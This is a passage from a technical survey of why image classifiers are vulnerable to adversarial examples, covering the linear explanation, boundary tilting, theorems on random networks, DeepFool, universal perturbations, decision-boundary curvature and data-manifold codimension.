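Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the argument omits the growth of the original score w·x. The shift w·δ grows with n, but so can w·x, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. If both grow at the same rate, a larger picture is no easier to attack.

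They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of pixels n by 51, and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases.

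They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The pictures are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is always random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of each class had weights near zero on the left half and near 1 on the right. A black picture then scores about 0 and a white one about 5,000, with the boundary at 2,500. The aligned perturbation with a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by only 157. Reaching the boundary requires turning the whole right half mid-grey, and at that point a person can't tell the class either.

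Tanay and Griffin's third complaint was that the MNIST results don't resemble those for deep networks. A change of 0.16 per pixel is about 42 brightness steps and easy to see, whereas changes averaging less than 2 steps fooled AlexNet. The perturbations for GoogLeNet look like noise, but the weights of the linear MNIST classifiers look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, so moving a digit along them makes it look somewhat more like the other digit. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) calls a perturbation consistent if it leaves the true class unchanged and inconsistent if it changes it. The only successful attacks on the half-black pictures are inconsistent, and the attacks on linear MNIST classifiers are closer to inconsistent than those on GoogLeNet.

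### When each side is right

The dispute comes down to a ratio. For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest ℓ∞ budget that reaches the boundary is exactly

ε* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

Suppose every weight has size m, and write the distance of the score from the boundary as amn, where a is the average amount per pixel by which the picture agrees with the weights. Then ε* = a, which does not depend on n. Whether the classifier is vulnerable therefore depends on how much evidence each pixel contributes.

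For the half-black pictures, a is 0.5 over the pixels that count, so only a drastic change works. Enlarging a digit increases the evidence in proportion to the number of pixels, so a stays the same, as Tanay and Griffin found. If a picture agrees with the weights only by chance, however, almost as many pixels count against the answer as for it. Most of the terms in the score then cancel, so the score grows only as √n and a shrinks as 1/√n. With 3,072 pixel values that typically differ from their average by 0.25, a is about 0.0045, and moving each value by little more than one brightness step changes the answer.

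Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that linearity and a large n are not sufficient. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument holds for classifiers whose scores combine a lot of weak or conflicting evidence. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that adversarial examples arise when the boundary lies close to the data, which for a linear classifier means that a is small. Neither argument determines how small a is for a real network.

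### Gradient size and the number of pixels

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that Goodfellow and colleagues had treated m as fixed, whereas engineers make a unit's weights smaller when it has more inputs. The random weights with which a network starts training typically have size 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, which keeps signals from growing or dying out from layer to layer. Putting m = 1/√n into εmn gives a shift of ε√n. The unit's ordinary output stays about the same size, so vulnerability should grow as √n. The weights would have to shrink as 1/n for vulnerability not to grow.

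They proved a version of this for untrained deep networks. For almost any network of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLUs, ‖∇L‖₁ grows as √n, whatever the number and arrangement of the layers. A deeper network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but the standard starting weights shrink each path's contribution just enough to compensate. The theorem does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

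To test whether training removed this growth, the team enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size, but the average ‖∇L‖₁ on test images still grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became more vulnerable.

Differences between the classifiers explain why this seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin's result with enlarged digits. Enlarged pictures contain no new information, and a classifier can ignore the enlargement by averaging each block of copied pixels. This divides each original weight among the copies, so the weights shrink as 1/n. The linear support vector machine, which is penalized for large weights, did roughly this. The convolutional networks did not, although they could have represented such a function.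 Strong adversarial training eventually removed the growth with n, but accuracy had fallen by the time the growth was almost gone. On real photographs, adversarial training gave better results at the original resolution than on shrunken copies, so extra pixels are useful to a classifier that handles them well.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured how much of a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples the gradient alone accounts for, which they call first-order vulnerability. They trained CIFAR-10 networks by several methods, some with PGD examples and some with a direct penalty on the gradient. Across all methods, the average gradient size predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, and the gradient penalty gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness as PGD training. However, they limited perturbations to 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 brightness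 steps. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is six times as large, and a linear approximation becomes less accurate as perturbations grow.

### Theorems about random networks

Since 2020, mathematicians have proved that networks with random weights are vulnerable to adversarial examples, mostly by showing that these networks are almost linear. In this setting, the network outputs a single number f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution, as they are before training. The n entries of x have a typical size of 1, so ‖x‖₂ is about √n, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

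A single linear unit gives a rough estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. If its weights have size 1/√n, then f(x) = w·x is a sum of n terms of about that size with random signs, so its magnitude is about 1. The gradient is w, whose length is also about 1 because the n squared weights are each about 1/n. The distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, is therefore about 1, while the image's length is about 55.

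Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, sketch the general argument as three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability for a fixed input x:

1. The output is small: |f(x)| ≤ a, for some constant a.
2. The gradient is large: ‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≥ C, for some constant C.
3. The gradient is nearly constant nearby: it changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance 2a/C of x.

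If f(x) is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C changes the predicted class. By the second and third lemmas, the slope along this path is at least C − C/3 = 2C/3, so the output falls by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. It started at no more than a, so it is now negative. Neither a nor C grows with n, so the distance stays fixed while the image's length grows as √n. With some extra work, Daniely and Mehalel replace the continuous path with a single gradient step.

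The third lemma is the hard one, and it states the linear hypothesis precisely. It holds because a short step barely changes the input to most hidden units in a wide network. With one hidden layer, a step of length R changes a typical unit's input by only about R/√n. That input is usually about 1, so few ReLUs switch on or off, and the gradient stays almost the same.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first such theorem, which required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, even when a robust classifier exists for the task, so the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the task. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to wide networks with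 one hidden layer and showed that one step is enough. Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. In their experiments, a single step changed the answer for all 10,000 random inputs once the input dimension and the hidden layer's width both exceeded 50.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the same for networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also found that the result fails if the number of layers grows fast enough with n, because a random network then computes almost the same output for every input and there is no boundary nearby. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limits on width. Their proof needs f to be nearly linear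 only along the gradient, not in every direction around x.

Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, took longer to analyse because they reuse the same few weights across the whole picture and so contain much less independent randomness. Daniely's proof in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) doesn't use the gradient. Random first-layer weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the input in the space of pixel values is equivalent to drawing new weights. Concentration of measure then implies that almost every rotated version of the input is close to one with the opposite answer. This proves that adversarial examples exist but doesn't show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 theorem shows that a single gradient step finds them, and it reduces the distance to roughly ‖x‖₂/√n, essentially the smallest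 possible. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which rules out the standard ReLU. It also assumes that the number of values at each position doesn't increase much from one layer to the next. Ordinary image networks break this last assumption in the first layer, where those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, for instance, went from three colour values per pixel to 64.

### Trained networks and random ones

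The linear account explains why random noise is nearly harmless when an adversarial perturbation of the same size is not, and why a single gradient step so often succeeds. It doesn't explain why training fails to remove the vulnerability. A random network doesn't classify images correctly to begin with, and its output is close to zero for every image. Cross-entropy training keeps rewarding a larger gap between the right class and the others, so the first lemma no longer holds. If the gap grew tenfold and the gradient stayed the same, the boundary would be ten times as far away. A trained network can therefore remain vulnerable only if its gradient grows along with the gap.

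There is some evidence that it does, at least on new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, the gradients of the loss shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. The gap increased as √n, and they suggested that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the properties they had before training. In a small experiment on trained MNIST networks with two to eight layers, Daniely and Schacham rescaled the digits to length 28 and found adversarial examples for most of them within a few units. That is roughly the distance their theorem gives for random networks, but the cause may be different.

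Random and trained networks clearly differ in transfer. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random network is close to random noise. Two independent random networks therefore have nearly perpendicular gradients, so adversarial examples should hardly transfer between them. Trained networks share weak directions even when they have no training images in common, so those directions must come from what the networks learn. The 2014 proposal that every network resembles the same linear classifier is one explanation for the shared directions, but it assumes that the linear classifier's own weights are fragile, and the half-black pictures show that they need not be.

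The account also depends on how close to linear a trained network's scores remain over the length of a perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected resistance to perturbations to require more strongly nonlinear networks, but later measurements showed that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training.

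## From 2015: measuring the distance and shape of the boundary

The linear explanation assumes that a network's scores are close to linear around an image, which would make the decision boundary there almost flat. Starting in 2015, researchers measured how far the boundary lies from an image and how much it bends. A group at EPFL, a Swiss university, did much of the early work.

### The shortest way to the boundary

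For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²,

which has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula to networks by using it repeatedly. DeepFool calculates the gradient at the image, puts it in place of w, and moves the image to where the boundary would be if the network were linear. If the label has not changed, it calculates a new gradient at the new point and moves again. With more than two classes, it first divides each wrong class's gap to the correct score by the length of the difference between the two gradients, then heads for the class with the smallest result. At the end it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it lands on the other side.

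A linear network would need one step. DeepFool typically needed fewer than three, which suggests that the networks were close to linear along this path. On average, the perturbations were 0.19% as long as the image for GoogLeNet and 2.3% for a CIFAR-10 network. The 2013 search found perturbations of almost the same length for the CIFAR-10 network, but it took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. All these distances are upper limits on the true distance to the boundary, because DeepFool can miss a nearer part of it.

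The length of the perturbations also mattered for training. After five extra passes through the training data with DeepFool's perturbations, the boundaries of the MNIST networks were about 50% further from the images. Training on fast gradient sign examples sometimes brought the boundary closer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the perturbations in those examples were too large, since a big enough change can turn a 1 into a real 7. Stretching DeepFool's perturbations to two or three times their length also made the trained networks less robust.

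### Random directions

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an image, and let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. A step of length t in another direction v, also of length 1, advances t(v·u) towards the boundary. It therefore arrives when

t = r / |v·u|,

going backwards along v if v points away. For a random v, the inner product v·u is typically about 1/√n, since the n squared coordinates of v add up to 1 and so average 1/n. The distance along a random direction is therefore about r√n. For an ImageNet picture, √n is about 388.

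The same argument applies to an attacker who chooses the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The part of u in the subspace has a length of about √(m/n), so the distance to the boundary within the subspace is about r√(n/m). If the subspace has 1% of the full number of dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one, and this larger perturbation may still be invisible.

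Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for flat boundaries and extended it to boundaries that bend gently. For a random 1% of the dimensions, the extension requires that any ball touching the boundary from either side can grow to a radius of at least 500r without crossing it. They could not check this condition directly on a network, so they tested the prediction instead. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the boundary within a random 1% of the dimensions was only 4% to 10% greater than the predicted r√(n/m). In the two-dimensional slices they drew, the boundary was nearly straight except at corners where two wrong classes met.

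### One perturbation for most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that changes the label of nearly every image. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current perturbation does not change an image's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the shortest addition that does, adds it, and shrinks the total back to within the size limit.

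The table gives the share of 50,000 ImageNet test images whose label changed, whether or not the original label was right. No pixel value moved by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The team used 10,000 other images to make each perturbation.

| Network | Perturbation made for this network | Perturbation made for VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
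| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The algorithm needs few images. With 500, or one for every two ImageNet classes, it changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's answers. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports that a different method changed over 40% of answers with 64 images. After VGG-F was trained on a pool of ten universal perturbations, a newly made one still changed 76.2% of the network's answers, down from 93.7%. Repeating the process brought no further improvement.

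The length of a universal perturbation indicates how closely the boundaries near different images are aligned. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 changed 85% of the labels, while random noise of that length changed 10%. Noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image, so by the √n rule the nearest boundary is about 50 away. A universal perturbation not much longer than 50 would work on many images if their boundaries all faced the same way, but it would need a length of about 20,000 if the boundaries faced unrelated directions. The actual length is in between, so the boundaries are partly aligned.

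Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the alignment directly. The shortest perturbation for an image meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. They collected these perturbations for many images and found that most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. A random vector from the 100 main directions of this subspace changed the label of 38% of new images, nearly four times as many as ordinary noise of the same length.

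### Where the boundary bends

A vector drawn at random from those 100 directions does much worse than the best universal perturbation, partly because the algorithm searches for the best direction. The group came to believe that curvature matters too.

A plane containing the perpendicular at a boundary point and one direction along the boundary cuts the boundary in a curve. The boundary's curvature in that direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. The principal curvatures come from n − 1 mutually perpendicular directions, starting with the one in which the boundary bends most. In this literature, curvature is positive when the boundary curls around the image, which brings it closer in sideways directions, and negative when the boundary bends away.

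*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that some principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth in random networks. Trained networks looked much flatter. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the boundary's curvature at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, a few were large, and negative ones outweighed positive ones. The strongly curved directions were largely the same from image to image. Adversarial perturbations had 60% to 64% of their length in the subspace spanned by the 200 most important of these directions, compared with 25% for random noise. The networks were also much more robust to noise outside this subspace than inside it.

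Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017, published under a new title in 2018) that short universal perturbations exist whenever the boundaries near most images curve around those images along the same directions. They averaged the curvature over 100 training images for a small CIFAR-10 network and picked random vectors from the most positively curved directions. These vectors changed the network's labels for nearly 85% of new images at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. Vectors from the subspace of shortest perturbations did worse. The most curved directions for two different networks also overlapped, which helps explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

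### Counting the ways across

An image may have many independent directions that lead to an error. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to count them. They treated the loss as linear near the image. If k mutually perpendicular directions each have an inner product of at least α with the gradient's direction, the squares of those inner products add up to at most 1, so k can be no more than 1/α². A perturbation of length ε reaches a flat boundary at distance r if α is at least r/ε, so at most (ε/r)² perpendicular directions can reach it. They built that many perturbations and checked which ones caused an error.

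With an ℓ2 budget of 5, which is large for MNIST, they found an average of 44 such perturbations per image for a fully connected network, about 25 of which also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2.

Paiton and colleagues later found a flaw in the counts. Tramèr and colleagues had reset any pixel that left the legal range, which changes the direction of the perturbation. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no two of the resulting perturbations were exactly perpendicular, so 44 and 25 are not reliable counts of dimensions. The success of the random mixtures does not require the perturbations to be perpendicular, so it is still evidence that the errors fill a broad region.

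Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two networks' boundaries are. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation that goes slightly past one boundary therefore usually crosses both. These measurements do not explain why the boundaries are in similar places. Transfer is not inevitable, since the team built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers.

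Attackers who can only query a network often search a small subspace of the inputs. One such attack, SimBA, succeeds on ImageNet more than 98% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 of the roughly 150,000 pixel values. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) gives conditions under which a small subspace is enough. An image's margin here is f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂, which would be its distance to the boundary if the network were linear. The result assumes that projecting the gradient onto the subspace keeps at least a share α of its length at nearly every image, and that the gradient is rarely weak and changes slowly over the length of the perturbation. An attacker with budget ε can then fool the network on at least roughly the share of images whose margin is below αε/2, where the factor of 2 allows for some nonlinearity.

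For a random subspace of k dimensions, α is about √(k/n). Dohmatob and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose input coordinates each follow a standard normal distribution. With n = 3,072, an input's length is typically 55. With a budget of 7.4, an attacker limited to a random 55-dimensional subspace can change the answer for about 68% of inputs. A subspace built from the main directions of the network's gradients has a larger α and needs fewer dimensions, which is why methods based on shared directions work well. Except in the universal case, the attacker still chooses a different perturbation within the subspace for each image.

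### Fifty perpendicular directions

The measurements by Paiton and colleagues are the most detailed so far. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + c‖δ‖₂,

where L is the loss and c sets the penalty on length. The perturbation had to change the label, keep every pixel in the legal range, and be perpendicular to all the perturbations already found for that image. The first one therefore heads for the nearest boundary, and each later one heads for the nearest boundary still available. They stopped at 50, which the search reached for every image.

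They mainly compared two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given ℓ2 distance. These counts are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
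|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

With ordinary training, the boundary was within 0.5 of every image even in the tenth direction, and people could not easily see the perturbations even in the fiftieth. With adversarial training, the boundary was several times as far away, and the perturbations became visible at around the twentieth direction.

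The team then drew 100 random directions from each subspace by combining the perturbations it had already found, and searched for the boundary along each one. The distances grew smoothly as the team added dimensions, mostly over the first few. The boundary was usually only slightly further away between the measured directions than along them, though in a few slices it was much further. These distances may be somewhat too low because the team left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the legal pixel range. This excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the other.

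If the boundary were flat, the first perturbation would meet it at a right angle, and every direction perpendicular to that perturbation would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. With ten classes, at most nine boundaries separate the correct class from a wrong one, so flat boundaries could account for about nine perpendicular directions. Unless the search was very inaccurate, finding 50 such directions means that the boundary bends towards the image in at least some of them.

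The pattern held for a larger network, a WideResNet-70, but less well for MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images. With ordinary training, a perturbation of length 2 fooled the network on about 98% of digits in the first direction but only about 5% in the tenth. The slow growth in distance therefore describes CIFAR-10 more than networks in general.

For the curvature measurements, the team used 50 of the images and the first ten directions for each. They trained the networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs, because curvature depends on second derivatives. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary bent much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images, and tended to increase the variety of wrong classes nearby.

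### Comparing the curvature measurements

These results mostly agree with those of 2017 and 2018. A boundary that is nearly flat in most directions but curved in a few dozen is consistent with both the √(n/m) rule for random subspaces and the 50 perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10. In both sets of measurements, average curvature near images also tends to be negative in ordinary networks. The positive curvature behind universal perturbations is compatible with a negative average because it occurs in only a few directions, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for specifically.

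Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong because they fail on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the formula from *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* had an average error of 0.1. But such a sphere has nine principal curvatures, and the formula returns those nine correctly plus a zero for the direction pointing straight out. The zero accounts for the entire error, so the formula is sound once it is discarded. A version that Moosavi-Dezfooli published in 2019 had errors of up to 150,000 because, as printed, it does not scale the gradient to length 1. Paiton and colleagues allow that the earlier papers may still have computed the right values in practice. The exact sizes of the curvatures in those papers are uncertain, but the broad pattern is not in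 much doubt.

It is harder to say whether curvature causes vulnerability. Adversarial training both moves the boundary away from the data and flattens it, so comparing networks trained with and without it cannot separate the two effects.

### Pockets and linearity

These measurements are evidence against the 2013 idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. Errors begin close to an image in dozens of perpendicular directions and in most mixtures of them, and the same perturbation leads to errors near most images. Fawzi and colleagues also looked for paths between adversarial examples and ordinary images that the network puts in the same class. For all 1,000 ImageNet pairs they tried, they found a path on which the label stayed the same at every point they checked. This suggests, for example, that a whale image perturbed to be classified as a turtle lies in the same region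 as real turtles. The average curvature is negative, which means that the wrong region bulges towards the image, as a pocket would, but most of the curvatures are too close to zero for a closed pocket nearby. The 2013 idea was right that random noise almost never leads to these errors, and the √n rule explains why.

The linear explanation does better. It explains why DeepFool needs few steps, why noise is harmless and why attacks in random subspaces succeed. But it does not explain why there are many perpendicular directions or why the curved ones are more powerful, and it does not fit the flatter boundaries that adversarial training produces.

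Whether a flat boundary is safe depends on its distance from the input. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, no perturbation within the budget can reach a flat boundary that is 1 away. If the boundary is 0.1 away, up to (0.5/0.1)² = 25 mutually perpendicular perturbations within the budget can reach it, although random noise would typically need a length of 5.5. Flatness makes the distance easy to predict from the gradient, because the boundary cannot curve closer in some other direction. The distance is the gap between the scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient.

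A small experiment with pictures of clothing supports the same conclusion. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained networks adversarially with two different budgets and recorded each step of PGD attacks on them. The loss rose in similar ways and the gradients kept their direction about equally well, yet the networks' robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps the attack needed to change the label distinguished the networks.

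## From 2016: boundaries that run close to the data manifold

Measurements show that the boundary passes very close to ordinary images, but they don't explain why. One family of explanations starts from the fact that ordinary images occupy very little of the cube. A photograph of a cat can change in a limited number of ways and still look like a photograph. The cat can turn its head, the light can fade or the camera can move, but almost any other change to the pixels produces something no camera would record. The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved region, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the cube.

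At each image, the directions that run along the manifold make up its tangent space. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) describes these as the slight changes that keep an image "within the realm of natural images". The directions perpendicular to them make up the normal space. If the manifold has k dimensions, the normal space has n − k dimensions, a number called the codimension. A 20-dimensional manifold in the CIFAR-10 cube, for example, would have a codimension of 3,052. A random direction would then be almost perpendicular to the manifold, with typically √(20/3,072), or 8%, of its length lying along it.

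In ordinary training, the loss depends directly only on the network's outputs for the training images, which all lie on or near the manifold. Two boundaries can therefore classify every natural image the same way, and have the same accuracy on any test set, even if one stays far from the manifold and the other runs right beside it.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin showed how a boundary can end up beside the data without making more mistakes. Suppose each input has two coordinates. In one class x₁ = −1 and in the other x₁ = 1, while x₂ varies only between −0.01 and 0.01 in both. The obvious boundary is the line x₁ = 0, at a distance of 1 from every input. Now tilt this line about the origin by an angle θ, so that it becomes

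x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ = 0.

The distance from the input (1, 0) to the boundary is cos θ, which is 0.5 at 60°, 0.10 at 84° and 0.017 at 89°. At 89° the boundary is only 1° from the line on which the two classes lie, but it still classifies every input correctly. Mistakes start when tan θ exceeds 100, at about 89.4°. The shortest perturbation to the boundary at 89° moves (1, 0) to about (0.9997, −0.017), which hardly changes x₁, the only coordinate that distinguishes the classes. Reaching the boundary by changing x₁ alone would still take a step of length 1.

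Tanay and Griffin also calculated how many labels a tilt changes when the data follow a bell curve in both directions. If the spread in the direction of the tilt is s times the spread in the other direction, tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ relabels a share

(1/π) × [arctan(s tan θ₂) − arctan(s tan θ₁)]

of the inputs. With s = 0.001, tilting from 9° to 81° relabels 0.2% of them and brings the boundary about six times closer. Continuing to 89.1° relabels about 2% and brings it about sixty times closer than at the start. Accuracy on natural data therefore reveals very little about the tilt.

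In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the tilt came from overfitting. They went back to their half-black and half-white pictures, on which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples, and replaced 5% of each class with random noise. With a penalty on large weights, the classifier's weight vector stayed within 3° of the line joining the two class averages. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted every training picture, including the noise, and the angle grew to 87°. A barely visible, noise-like perturbation could then change its answer. On MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle grew from 4° to 83° as they weakened the penalty. An intermediate penalty gave the lowest test error. With weaker penalties, the classifier fitted its training digits using directions in which digits hardly vary.

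A standard preprocessing step, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, produced an extreme case. The linear classifier trained on the rescaled digits had a test error of 1.5%, but perturbations with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ fooled it. Random noise of a similar size would probably have fooled it too, so it was more fragile than deep networks are.

Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting also tilts the decision boundaries of deep networks, but in a curved form. This would explain why adversarial perturbations for these networks look like noise. Like any account based on overfitting, it does not easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST, although the two halves do share their low-variance directions. Overfitting may also be unnecessary, since later theorems show that the training process itself can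 produce fragile boundaries in networks trained on low-dimensional data.

### More directions off the manifold

The tilted line needs only one direction in which the data hardly vary, and real images have thousands. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argued that high codimension is a key reason adversarial examples are so common. They considered the tube of all points within a distance ε of the manifold. A classifier is robust if it is correct throughout this tube. Being correct on the manifold is a much weaker requirement, because the manifold has k dimensions while the tube has all n dimensions of the input space.

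To vary the codimension alone, they placed two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. Each circle was a class, with 1,000 training points. Averaged over 20 training runs, networks with ordinary training became steadily easier to fool as the dimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, classified the same adversarial examples almost perfectly, so the extra dimensions had not made the classes harder to tell apart.

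They also measured the angle between the perturbations and the normal space. It was under 10° for 88% of perturbations at codimension 1, 97% at codimension 10, 96% at codimension 100 and 93% at codimension 500. The last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because about 92% of random directions would also be within 10° of the normal space at codimension 100, and almost all would be at 500. At codimension 1, only 11% of random directions would be, but the normal space there is the line from one circle towards the other, so moving along it is the sensible way to change the class. The drop in robustness is better evidence for the codimension argument than these angles are.

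### Why training on balls covers so little

Adversarial training protects a ball around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls fill a vanishing share of the tube as the codimension grows. For N training points on a manifold of k-dimensional volume V, the share is at most roughly

(2π/(n − k))^(k/2) × N·ε^k / V,

provided that the manifold doesn't bend too sharply for a tube of that width.

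In one of their test datasets, each class is a flat square sheet with sides of length 20, and the sheets are 2 apart. Balls of radius 1 around a grid of 225 training points per sheet cover both sheets. But in 100 dimensions, the balls fill less than 4% of the tube of radius 1 around the sheets, and in 3,072 dimensions, about 0.1%.

This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer surface. By Pythagoras, a point 0.99 from the sheet is within 1 of a training point only if the spot directly beneath it is within √(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.14, of that training point. Most spots on the sheet are further than that from every training point.

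In this flat setting, a method that guarantees correct answers only inside its balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier to be correct throughout the tube. For k = 20, that is about 1,000 times. The comparison treats every point outside the balls as misclassified, but a real network extends its answers beyond them in some orderly way and may classify uncovered parts of the tube correctly.

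Khoury and Hadfield-Menell adversarially trained a network on the sheets with a perturbation budget of 1, but still easily found adversarial examples with smaller perturbations. The size needed shrank as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 helped, but the network remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 450 points.

Nearest neighbours also kept 78% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where an adversarially trained network fell to zero, but the adversarial examples were made to fool the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool them. Their true robust accuracy can't be 78%, because at that budget an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey.

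### A different best boundary for each norm

Even complete knowledge of the manifold would not determine where the boundary should go. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved, using the example of two concentric spheres, that the boundary furthest from the data in the ℓ∞ norm can be very close to the data in the ℓ2 norm.

If the radii are 1 and 3, the best ℓ2 boundary is the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 away from both classes. For the ℓ∞ norm, the balls are cubes. Suppose a cube rests on the north pole of the inner sphere and its upper corners just touch the outer sphere. Its centre is equally far from both classes in the ℓ∞ norm, so it lies on the best ℓ∞ boundary. In three dimensions the centre is 0.87 above the pole. In 3,072 dimensions a cube's corners are much farther from its centre relative to its width, so the cube must be much smaller, and its centre is only 0.05 above the pole. An attacker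 therefore needs an ℓ2 perturbation of just 0.05 to cross the best ℓ∞ boundary.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used this to explain why the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept only 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Other researchers, who had called this overfitting to one norm, had a model with the opposite weakness, with 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. The theorem covers spheres and doesn't prove the same for digits, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect a similar conflict wherever the data manifold is curved.

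### The dimpled manifold model

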